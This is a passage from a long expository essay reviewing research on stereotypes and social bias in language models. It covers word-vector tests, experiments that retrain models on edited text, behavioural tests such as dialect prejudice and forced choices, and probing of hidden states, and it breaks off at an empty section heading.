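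The most important reply is that a person can supply the judgement that the objective lacks. Even if training treats "hospital" and "she" alike, the trained model may compute them in ways that an engineer can change separately. In the invented example, making the pronoun independent of occupation raises the loss by only 0.0004 bits per token, and a penalty for departing from the original model would be about as small. But if the model uses one gender direction for stereotypes, kinship words and French grammar, removing it to reduce stereotypes would also damage the other two. If the association runs through many indirect links, a narrow change would miss most of them. The balloon comparison holds only if at least one of these conditions is true, which only experiments on trained models can establish.

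## Evidence from training data: counting words and changing the text

If next-token prediction creates stereotyped associations, a model's associations should resemble the statistics of its training text and should change when that text is changed. Word counts support the first prediction. Experiments that retrain models on altered text support the second, and they are stronger evidence because they show that the text is a cause.

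### A test for associations in word vectors

The best-known early study, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology to word vectors. In the original test, people sort words into categories that share a key, and most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. The adapted version, the word-embedding association test (WEAT), replaces reaction times with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

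The test needs two sets of target words, such as science words (S) and arts words (T), and two sets of attribute words, such as male words (A) and female words (B). For each target word c, it calculates how much closer c is to the male words than to the female ones:

g(c) = mean of cos(c, a) over A − mean of cos(c, b) over B

The bias score, or effect size, then compares the two sets of targets:

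effect size = (mean of g over S − mean of g over T) / (standard deviation of g over S and T together)

Suppose two science words have g values of 0.10 and 0.06, and two arts words have −0.04 and −0.08. The means differ by 0.14 and the standard deviation is 0.084, so the effect size is about 1.7. If all four values were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.7. WEAT therefore measures how cleanly the vectors separate the two sets of words, and small differences can produce a high score.

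Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe vectors trained on web text. GloVe, a relative of word2vec, learns from a table of co-occurrence counts. Princeton Alumni Weekly reported that the results mirrored eight common findings from the human test, including a preference for European American names over African American ones and a link between men and science. Caliskan told Popular Science, in *Language is training artificial intelligence to replicate human bias*, that the vectors' gender associations for 50 occupation names had a 90% correlation with 2015 US labor statistics.

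Jobs with more women in reality leaned further toward women in the vectors, but that correlation would be just as high if the text halved the share of women in every job. A model can therefore rank occupations by their share of women almost perfectly and still misrepresent the share in each one.

### Counting stereotypes in text

Labor statistics don't show which associations people regard as stereotypes. In *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022) paired the names of regional and religious groups with words for jobs, behaviour, food and clothing, and asked annotators in India whether society widely holds each association as a stereotype. Three annotators judged every pair, and three more judged those that at least two of the first three had called stereotypes. All six marked "Tamilian" with "mathematician" and "Marwari" with "business" as stereotypes, and four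 marked "Bihari" with "labourer".

Bhatt and colleagues found that, on average, the more annotators called a pair of words a stereotype, the more often the two words appeared in the same sentence. This was true in Wikipedia and in IndicCorp, a collection of 54 million English sentences from Indian news and magazines. A measure based on PMI showed a similar trend, so the result does not just reflect how common the words are. They also tested two models that fill in blanks in sentences. MuRIL, which was trained on more Indian text than the other, produced more of the stereotyped words.

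Only 15 regional pairs and 52 religious pairs in the study had three or more votes, so the averages at the top of the scale depend on few examples. The researchers also kept only pairs whose terms appeared together somewhere in IndicCorp, which leaves out stereotypes that people hold but rarely write down.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared a language model with its training text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both its OLMo models and their training data. For each of 220 occupations, Thaler and colleagues sampled 100,000 documents from Dolma, the training text of OLMo 7B, and counted male and female words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations, and most occupations had a smaller share of women in the text than in the US workforce. They then had the model continue phrases such as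 "On a typical day, the carpenter". Occupations with more female words in the training text also had more women in the model's output, whatever the type of prompt.

A correlation like this doesn't show which text the model learned from. Documents about nurses differ from documents about engineers in far more than their pronouns. They contain more female first names, more mentions of midwives and more words about caring, and the model could have learned the association from any of these. The correlation also doesn't show how much the output would change if someone altered only the pronouns, which takes an experiment to measure.

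### Swapping pronouns and training again

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment on the 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo 2. They measured bias with WinoBias, a test made of sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." Each sentence is paired with a copy that uses the opposite pronoun, and the model must identify whom the pronoun refers to. They selected the pairs in which a model answered correctly when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and incorrectly when it didn't.

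They then returned to an earlier saved copy of the model and edited the training text that came next. In documents that mentioned the chosen male-dominated jobs, they changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones. In a separate run, they did the reverse for female-dominated jobs. The edits affected between 4.5% and 12.1% of documents but less than 1% of tokens. After retraining, the accuracy gap between stereotyped and reversed sentences was smaller in both models and for both groups of jobs.

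Training a model twice on identical text gave slightly different results, so the researchers repeated each run three times and compared the edited runs with reruns on the original text. These checks make it unlikely that chance or the extra training caused the change. The size of the effect is less certain, particularly for the larger model, where one of the two comparisons used only 18 pairs of sentences.

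An earlier experiment changed much more text. In *Pythia*, Biderman and colleagues (2023) took four models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights and repeated the last 7% of their training, about 21 billion tokens, after changing all masculine pronouns to feminine ones. They also tried this with the last 21% of training for a model with 1.4 billion weights. The change reduced stereotyped answers on WinoBias at every size, and the largest model went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the opposite one. Scores also fell on CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped version. Biderman and colleagues describe the effect on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, as marginal.

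Replacing every "he" with "she" doesn't balance the text and could teach a model to prefer "she", but a general preference for "she" can't easily explain why the largest model reversed. If half the test concerned female-dominated jobs, a model that always chose "she" would give the stereotyped answer about half the time. The swap in *Rewriting History* is still the cleaner test because it targeted particular jobs and worked in both directions.

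Both experiments show that an association can still change after a model has learned it. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, altered text in the last 7% of training outweighed the text in the first 93%. The experiments don't show that pronouns near job titles were the only source of the bias, and the other results in *Rewriting History* suggest that such direct pairings rarely explain all of a bias.

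Those results concern facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. Nadkarni and colleagues took facts that a model had just learned and replaced the recent documents that contained both names in the fact. Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above always guessing the most common answer. To stop the learning completely, they had to replace every recent document containing either name, or 17% to 44% of all recent documents. The model may have learned part of each fact from earlier documents, or from chains of documents that connect the two names indirectly.

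### Removing the most influential articles

Removing articles from the training data shows that some can affect a measured bias much more than others. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) trained GloVe vectors on twenty years of New York Times articles. The vectors linked science with men and the arts with women, with a WEAT effect size of 1.14. Retraining once for every article would have taken too long, so the researchers estimated mathematically how removing each one would change the effect size. They checked these estimates by removing groups of articles and retraining, and the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones.

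Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, 0.07% of the collection, reversed the score. Removing the top 10,000, less than 1%, lowered the score of separately trained word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11. Neither the GloVe nor the word2vec vectors became noticeably worse at completing analogies. Random deletions of similar size almost never made a significant difference.

This seems to conflict with the mathematical result that deleting the sentences that state an association most directly doesn't remove it, because other words carry the same information. The results differ because of how Brunet and colleagues chose what to delete. In a smaller Wikipedia collection, removing the ten articles chosen by a simple co-occurrence count lowered the score by 4%, while removing the ten chosen by their own method lowered it by 40%. Some of the most influential New York Times articles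 contained none of the test's science or arts words, but did contain synonyms of them along with some of the test's male or female words.

It was easy to see why many of the influential articles affected the bias. A list of new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all of them men, increased it, while an article about barriers facing women in astronomy reduced it.

Word frequency also helped make astronomy prominent. "Astronomy" was the rarest science word in the test, and "hers" was the rarest female word. A rare word's vector depends on few sentences, so a handful of articles can change it a lot, and WEAT weights rare and common words equally. Brunet and colleagues acknowledge that this helps explain why removing so little text reversed the score. The experiment is good evidence that particular articles affect the vectors, but a reversed score doesn't mean the vectors had lost most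 of their gender associations.

*Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) used a similar search to choose text for further training. Fine-tuning word vectors on the examples with the most influence on bias always lowered the WEAT score and sometimes removed the measured bias. The same caution applies, since the method used WEAT both to choose the examples and to measure the result.

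### Balancing the text, or filtering it

Counterfactual data augmentation adds text instead of removing it. For each sentence that calls a nurse "she", developers add a copy that says "he". If they add a swapped copy of every gendered sentence in the corpus, the two pronouns become equally common after every occupation. In the invented example with nurses and engineers, a model trained on the augmented text would give each pronoun a probability of 50%, which would barely raise its average loss on the original text.

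Mirroring also deals with indirect links, because "midwife" and "maternity" would appear with "he" as often as with "she", but developers have to decide what else to swap. If they swap pronouns but leave names alone, "he" will follow "Mary" half the time, and the model will lose a useful clue. If they swap names as well, they will create false statements about real people. Someone has to list which links between words and gender are worth keeping, and Resnik says that judgement can't come from the training objective. Biderman and colleagues note that earlier studies had some success with a version that requires less training, fine-tuning an existing model on a small balanced dataset.

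Filtering works well when the unwanted text is about a recognisable subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical ability out of language models by filtering their training text. Filtering individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities. For the largest models, medical ability fell about as much as it would have if they had been trained with 7,000 times less computing power.

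A stereotype would be harder to filter out, because much of the text that models learn it from is unobjectionable. A classifier can learn to recognise a passage about drug doses, but a true story about a nurse named Anna contains nothing to flag. The story's contribution to the stereotype depends on how many other stories resemble it. Removing large amounts of ordinary writing could well reduce general capability too. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models with enough training benefit even from text that developers usually discard as low quality.

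### When the text departs from the world

Writers tend to leave out what readers already assume, so they mention unusual things disproportionately often. Researchers call this reporting bias. For example, the phrase "male nurse" is more common than "female nurse" because most nurses are women. Someone who counted only adjectives would conclude that nurses are usually men, the opposite of what they would conclude from counting pronouns.

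A good language model has to reproduce both patterns, so it must make "male" more likely than "female" just before "nurse" and "she" more likely than "he" afterwards. A single stored number for how far "nurse" leans toward women can't produce both results unless later layers use it in different ways. The counts fit both explanations. The representational explanation can account for both patterns if the model stores an expectation that nurses are women, which makes it worth mentioning that a nurse is a man. On the functional explanation, the model may just have two separate tendencies, one for adjectives and one for pronouns.

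### When the model departs from the text

Models can also exaggerate a skew in their training text, which researchers call bias amplification. Thaler and colleagues scored each occupation by how far it was from an even split between men and women. The average score was 0.25 in Dolma, equivalent to a 75–25 split, and 0.35 in the output of the base model (before any post-training), equivalent to an 85–15 split. For construction jobs, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.43.

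The cross-entropy loss penalises overstatement, so a perfect predictor would not exaggerate the skew on text like its training data. Some sampling settings exaggerate whatever is most likely, but the skew also grew when the researchers sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities. Part of the increase may come from how they counted. In the training text, "The mechanic handed her the keys" counts as a female word near "mechanic", although the woman is presumably the customer. In the model's output, the researchers used only passages with gendered words of a single gender, which excludes many such cases. The training text may therefore describe mechanics themselves as male more often than the counts suggest.

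If the exaggeration is real, a shared default that workers are men could explain why it appears in so many occupations. But the model could also slightly overuse "he" in all sentences, whether or not they are about workers. Since men were the majority in most occupations in Dolma, this would raise the average score without strengthening any particular stereotype.

Post-training shifted one model in the other direction, toward female characters. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four successive versions of OLMo 3 to write about workers in 15 occupations. The prompts did not state the workers' gender. Even the base model made workers female more often than they are in US labor statistics, except in the most male-dominated jobs. Fine-tuning on example answers multiplied the odds of a female character by 2.31, and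 by the end of post-training the odds were 3.14 times those of the base model. If half of the base model's characters in an occupation were women, the share would rise to 70% after fine-tuning and 76% by the end of post-training.

Word counts in the fine-tuning text do not explain this shift toward women. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Thaler and colleagues saw a similar shift in an earlier OLMo model and suggested that more balanced fine-tuning text caused it. That is plausible for their model, whose original text was heavily male, but less so for OLMo 3. The base model and the later versions also received differently worded prompts, which may account for some of the change at the fine-tuning stage.

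The differences between occupations remained large. Relative to artists, secretaries in the stories had about eight times the odds of being female, and carpenters had less than a hundredth. Post-training seems to have made women more common overall while leaving the occupational stereotypes in place. Either a change to one shared gender pattern or many small changes that all happened to favour women could have this effect. Gadhia and colleagues assumed in their statistical model that each stage shifts the odds equally for every occupation, so their results can't show whether the shift was uniform.

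### Why changing the text does not reveal the form

These experiments do not show whether a model stores a stereotype. Johnson's neighbour program, for example, judges people's computer skills by looking up others of similar age. If a programmer removes the old people labelled "bad" from its table, the program will stop giving that label to other old people. A different program might use the same examples to form and store the rule that old people are bad with computers, then apply that rule each time. Training it on the reduced table would prevent it from forming the rule. Removing the examples therefore has the same effect on both programs' judgments, although only the second would store a stereotype from the full table.

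Retraining can adjust any of a language model's weights. When Nadkarni and colleagues reduced the bias on WinoBias, training may have altered one gender pattern that many layers use, or thousands of separate links between job titles and pronouns. Either way, the experiment shows that the edited text affects the association.

Researchers could narrow the possibilities by swapping only the English pronouns in documents about nurses, retraining the model, and checking whether it also changes the first names it gives nurses or the gender it chooses for a nurse in a French translation. A shared representation would be more likely if the names and translations changed along with the pronouns, while separate tendencies would be the better explanation if only the pronouns changed. Even a broad change would be indirect evidence, though, because retraining could have altered several separate mechanisms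 at once.

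## Evidence from behaviour: what models say and decide

Behavioural tests change only the cue to someone's social group in a text. If a model's conclusions then shift in the same direction across many texts, the model reliably draws stereotyped conclusions from group cues, which is roughly what Johnson means by a social bias. Experimenters can run these tests even on commercial chatbots whose weights they cannot see. The results depend heavily on how they ask, because many models that reject an openly stated stereotype still reproduce it in less direct tasks.

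### Pairing names with words

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Implicit Association Test to chat models. In one version, the model receives seven words about home and family and seven about work, in random order, and has to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is the share of home words paired with "Julia" plus the share of work words paired with "Ben", minus 1. It is 1 if every pairing fits the stereotype and averages 0 if the model pairs them at random. On a similar list of school subjects, GPT-4 paired five of the seven arts subjects with "girl" and five of the seven sciences with "boy", a score of 0.43. When the choice was between "black" and "white", it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", a score of 1.

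The researchers tested 21 stereotypes in four categories (race, gender, religion and health) on eight post-trained models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and four models based on Llama. They found a consistent slant for 19 of the 21, although the one for sexual orientation favoured gay people. Bias was strongest for race, followed by gender, health and religion, and larger models tended to have higher bias scores. Over 33,600 prompts, the average score was above zero with a t statistic of 76, which is so large partly because t grows with the number of prompts. Dividing t by the square root of the number of prompts gives an average score about 0.42 standard deviations above zero, a moderate effect.

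A second task tests the models' decisions. Each model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple running two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, and then recommends who should lead which. Most of the models tended to give Julia the weddings workshop and Ben the management one. In a hiring version, GPT-4 more often recommended candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for the lower-status job. By the same calculation, the effect for decisions is about 0.22 standard deviations, half the size of the effect for word pairs. Models refused about 20% of the decision prompts and none of the word lists.

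GPT-4 did very well on direct questions. When a question gave too little information to tell which of two people had done something wrong, it correctly said so 98% of the time. It also rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people, yet it chose Ben over Julia for the management workshop. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found the same contrast in seven somewhat newer models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. They showed no bias against transgender people when asked directly, but usually paired negative words with "transgender" in both English and Spanish.

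A test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a model. The human test relies on reaction times, which models don't have, so *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) describes its adaptation as a measure of explicit semantic associations. Bai and colleagues also warn against comparing their scores with human ones. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality correlated only weakly or even negatively with their behaviour.

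The best reply is to show that a test predicts something else the model does. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) cites an adapted association test whose scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the model later wrote. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 both of their tasks in one prompt and found that the odds of a biased decision were 2.7 times as high when the pairing score was one point higher. If GPT-4 made biased decisions half the time at a score of 0, it would make them 73% of the time at a score of 1. However, the word pairs GPT-4 had just written were still in its context, so they could have influenced the decision directly. The decision task also closely mirrors the word task, as the researchers acknowledge, so the link may be weaker in ordinary use.

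### Whether forced choices create the association

The word test requires a name after every word, so it may produce associations that would never matter otherwise. For example, a model might give "Julia" a probability of 51% and "Ben" 49% after each home word. If it always writes the more likely name, it will write "Julia" every time, and a negligible preference will look like an absolute one. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 was less biased when it evaluated one person at a time. When it was asked whether female students should study science, its answer was yes 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities.

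Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, tested this objection by presenting the same material to ten open-weight models in two forms. In one, they asked whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher and, separately, whether it should hire James. In the other, they asked which of the two the school should hire, with the names in both orders. Preferences for one sex over the other were usually much stronger in the comparisons. The difference between the two forms disappeared when the text contained enough information to settle the question.

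Being forced to choose doesn't explain why a model's answers lean the same way, because a model without any preference would choose each person about equally often across both orders of the options. Marcuzzi and colleagues also let the models decline to answer. On one set of ambiguous questions, most models declined more than 90% of the time, and the slant in the remaining answers shrank for nine of the ten models. On other tests it hardly changed. Some models said they were choosing at random, but usually chose the same person again after the researchers swapped the options. When told to answer randomly, most models still showed a clear preference, though a few of the newer ones came close to an even split on some tests.

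The preference can also run against the stereotype. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) applied ten tests of occupational gender bias to ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. On a scale where positive scores fit male-favouring stereotypes, free descriptions of people scored +0.57 and decisions about whom a pronoun refers to scored +0.27. But when the models had to hire one of two equal candidates, the score was −0.37, in favour of women. In a similar test of social class, the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. Two well-known tests that use direct questions about stereotypes detected almost no bias, because the models nearly always gave neutral answers.

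Forced choices therefore seem to amplify any preference the model has in that setting, including one that post-training may have introduced. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results from one answer format may reflect the constraints of that format. A test can show that a model maps group cues to conclusions in a particular task, but showing that the mapping is general requires several kinds of task.

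### Knowing a stereotype and applying it

A model may pair "Julia" with "wedding" because it has correctly guessed that the prompt comes from a test of stereotypes. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes giving ChatGPT one of Bai and colleagues' prompts and then asking whether it could be wrong. ChatGPT's reply indicated that it had interpreted the prompt in light of stereotypical responses. Such explanations are weak evidence of how a model produced its answer, but this one is plausible because there is no correct way to match the words with the names.

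In the blog post *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica Hullman notes that a model needs certain offensive associations to describe stereotypes or historical facts, such as that men in many countries have worked outside the home more often than women. She also points out that there is no agreed way to sample prompts, so it isn't hard to find some that produce a large effect.

The wording of some tests makes this objection stronger. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) asks which option most people would consider typical, and accepts that this may measure knowledge of stereotypes rather than biased behaviour. It argues that applications would still be affected if these judgments shifted with the place, year or audience named in the prompt. Marcuzzi and colleagues also found some of the largest preferences when models judged which association was more unusual. A model that knew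 the stereotypes but never acted on them would answer both kinds of question in the same way.

Decisions about individuals are better evidence of social bias than word associations are. Recommending Ben rather than Julia for the management workshop applies a generalisation about men to him, which meets Johnson's condition that the output pair an individual with a feature stereotypical of the group. Pairing the word "black" with "agony" involves no individual, so on her account it isn't yet a social bias. Decisions are still open to the objection that a language model might respond to an invented workshop as it would to a story, and write what a typical author would write. But if a company uses the same model to assign real work, Julia loses the opportunity whether or not that objection is right.

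### Dialect and the gap between overt and covert stereotypes

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested models for stereotypes without naming a group. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and translations of them into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am" instead of "I be". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". Because the two versions have the same meaning, any consistent difference comes from the dialect.

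Researchers tested twelve versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 linked African American English most strongly with the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans instead, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Across the models, the covert stereotypes, which dialect alone brought out, were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded among Americans in a series of studies since 1933. The overt stereotypes, which appeared when a prompt named the group, were much more positive.

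Dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When the crime was first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. Further tests showed that a general bias against dialects or against non-standard spelling and grammar could not adequately explain these results.

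The gap between overt and covert stereotypes seems to come partly from training on human feedback, which only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had received. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, scoring the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The overt stereotypes improved from −0.22 to 1.05. The covert ones went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be chance. This is only one pair of models, but the results fit the explanation that raters penalised insulting statements about African Americans and rarely saw the effects of dialect.

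Newer models still show the dialect bias. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, yes-or-no questions about matched texts. On average, the models rated texts in African American English as professional 77 percentage points less often than their matches, and considered the writers hireable 31 points less often. The first gap may partly reflect conventions about formal writing, since "professional" can describe a text's style. Those conventions are a less convincing explanation for the 18-point gap in how often the models judged the speaker intelligent.

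In the same study, all 19 models rated people with Black or Arab first names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, but nearly all rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that post-training overcorrected the kind of discrimination that auditors check most often. The advantage that names gave in hiring ratings did not extend to dialect.

Naming the group does not always reduce bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models rate the same pairs of tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used. Labelling the dialects increased bias in two of the models when they rated both versions together, but reduced it in two when they rated each tweet separately. Hofmann and colleagues had asked for opinions about African Americans in general, whereas Kondapally,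 Smerdon and colleagues asked for ratings of particular tweets. The positive overt stereotypes may therefore depend as much on the question as on whether the prompt names the group.

### Post-training and race blindness

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 before and after post-training to look for a cause of the gap between models' answers to direct and indirect prompts. In the direct prompts, they asked whether the model agreed that "black" goes with negative words, guilt or weapons. In the indirect ones, they asked it to pair the words itself. In the 70-billion-parameter version, post-training reduced biased answers to the direct prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the indirect prompts, where 50% would be unbiased, it raised them from 64.1% to 91.4%.

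"Black" and "white" can refer to colours or races, and the researchers suspected that the post-trained model was treating them as colours. To check, they ran the indirect prompts through a smaller Llama 3, copied the hidden states for these words, and inserted them into another prompt asking whether the word referred to race or colour. The states from the post-trained model produced the answer "colour" more often than "race", while those from the base model produced neither answer much more often than the other. When the indirect prompts used names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake" instead, the post-trained model did represent race.

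They then strengthened the model's representation of race. Replacing the hidden states for "black" and "white" with ones from a text clearly about race reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in the early layers and had little effect after layer 18. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms lowered the figure to 42.4%. It also reduced bias on direct questions, although some versions of the fine-tuned model failed to give a clear answer about 17% of the time, up from 0.7%.

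In these results, post-training weakened the representation of race but left the link between "black" and negative words in place. This fits poorly with the view that a model with less representation of a group will be less biased about it, which seems reasonable because a model that can't tell who belongs to a group can't treat its members differently. Sun and colleagues propose that representing race also triggers the safeguards learned in post-training. If so, weakening the representation can disable the safeguards before it removes the association. The result is compatible with a stored stereotype, because a representation of race is different from a stored link between a race and a trait.

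The evidence that post-training increased *racial* bias is less convincing. The model may pair "black" with "agony" because of what the colour symbolises. When indirect prompts used racially distinctive names, the larger post-trained model gave biased answers only 38.5% of the time, below the unbiased level. Sun and colleagues reply that an association counts as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That standard is defensible for judging output, but it doesn't show that the model was judging people by race. Bai and colleagues' strongest results are ambiguous in the same way because they involved the word "black", and African names produced smaller biases. Sun and colleagues studied only Llama 3, so other models may differ.

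### Reasoning before answering

Many current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word-pairing test with and without this reasoning, using fifteen stereotypes for which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias. The average scores were:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
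|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the clearest because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they had to compare two models, GPT-4.1 without reasoning and o3 with it.

Reasoning weakened the link between race and guilt the most, followed by the link between gender and careers. It had almost no effect on the associations for skin tone and body weight. Apsel and Jones point out that "dark", "light", "fat" and "thin" have common meanings unrelated to people. This fits Sun and colleagues' proposal that a model corrects an association only when it represents the words as referring to a social group.

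Reasoning might also have weakened all associations learned from co-occurrence. Apsel and Jones tested this with words such as "cause" and "restore". Models rated these words as roughly neutral, but "cause" often appears near words like "damage" and "restore" near words like "peace". Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any model, so the reductions in the first experiment probably came from norms about social groups learned in post-training. A model might apply those norms from the start, or form the stereotyped answer first and then suppress it, and the scores don't show which it does.

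Marcuzzi and colleagues instead found that reasoning increased bias in forced comparisons. They tested only open-weight models, and Apsel and Jones found no benefit from reasoning in Llama, the one open-weight model they tested. The tasks also differ. When a question asks which of two associations is more unusual, reasoning may help the model apply its knowledge of stereotypes. Reasoning therefore does not reliably reduce bias, and a lower score on the word test may not carry over to other tasks.

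### What behaviour leaves undecided

These experiments establish bias in the functional sense for particular models and tasks, but they don't show whether a stored stereotype produces it. The models Törnberg tested favoured Black names in hiring but penalised African American English, and those Guey and colleagues tested described workers in stereotyped ways but preferred to hire women. These differences between tasks could come from separate tendencies, or from a single stored stereotype that post-training corrects only in some tasks.

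If one stored stereotype affected every task, a model with a strong stereotype should score high on all the tests. Guey and colleagues found that their tests' rankings of the models agreed no more than expected by chance. This is only weak evidence against a common source, because most of the tests were too unreliable to rank such similar models, and post-training may have corrected different tasks in different models.

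The outputs also don't show whether a model represents the group at all. In Hofmann and colleagues' experiment, "I be so happy" might lead the model to represent the speaker as Black, which might then raise the probability of "lazy". Or the grammar might raise that probability directly, because writers who mock the dialect use it alongside "lazy". Deleting a representation of race would block only the first route. To find out which route a model uses, researchers have to examine and change its hidden states, as Sun and colleagues did for two words in one family of models.

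## Evidence from inside the model: what is stored and what is used

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can record its hidden states as it processes a text, or change those states and see how the output changes. Recording the states shows what information they contain, and changing them shows what the output depends on, which is often only some of that information.

### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether layer 10 of a model contains the gender of the person a sentence describes. They run a few thousand labelled sentences through the model, half about women and half about men, and save the layer-10 vector for one token or the average over all tokens. They then train a probe, usually a logistic regression, on these vectors while keeping the model's own weights fixed. The probe multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight, adds the results and converts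 the total into a probability that the person is a woman. Finally, the researchers test the probe on new sentences. If it is right 95% of the time when guessing would give 50%, the layer contains information about gender in an easily readable form. Repeating this for every layer shows where the information is easiest to read.

A probe can also succeed by memorising words. A hidden state usually identifies the word it came from, so the probe may learn only that "waitress" and "Anna" go with one label and "waiter" and "Paul" with the other. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a check for this. A control task gives each word a random label, which the word keeps in every sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe can do well only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control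 task.

Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an older language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The more complex probe could have memorised most of its answers, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo.

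A weak probe result also doesn't prove that a model is unbiased. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) found that probes score almost perfectly when every text names a group, as in "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but scores fall quickly when most texts mention no group. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other, so 0.5 is guessing. If only 30% of texts mention a group, their formula gives a maximum score of 0.755, even if the probe separates those texts perfectly. With a small sample, such a result can be hard to distinguish from chance.

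### Information that a model does not use

Even a selective probe shows only that the researchers' classifier can use the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a linguistic property, such as the tense of a verb, with models trained on tasks that did not. Probes detected the property about equally well in both. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties from a model's vectors and found that probe accuracy for a property did not correlate with how much the model's word predictions depended on it.

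Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tracked this gap during the training of six Pythia models. By step 1,000 of 143,000, probes could read the variables almost perfectly at every model size. Xun then added the direction each probe had found to the model's hidden states. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, this changed the answers no more than random directions did. Adding one direction at one layer is a weak intervention, and the direction that best separates two classes may not be the one later layers respond to. Still, the result shows that engineers can't assume a direction that a probe can read will also control the model's answers.

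In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) rewrote requests for emails and job applications in styles that linguists associate with women or with men. The women's style, which has more hedges and tag questions such as "isn't it?", drew less formal replies. Signing the requests with a typical man's or woman's name had no measurable effect, although probes could identify the name's gender with 71.7% accuracy and the style with 98.8%. The model therefore seems to have information about the name's gender but not use it for this task. This comparison is loose, because the results on names seem to come from GPT-4 and the probes from a small Llama model.

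### Activation patching and its shortcut

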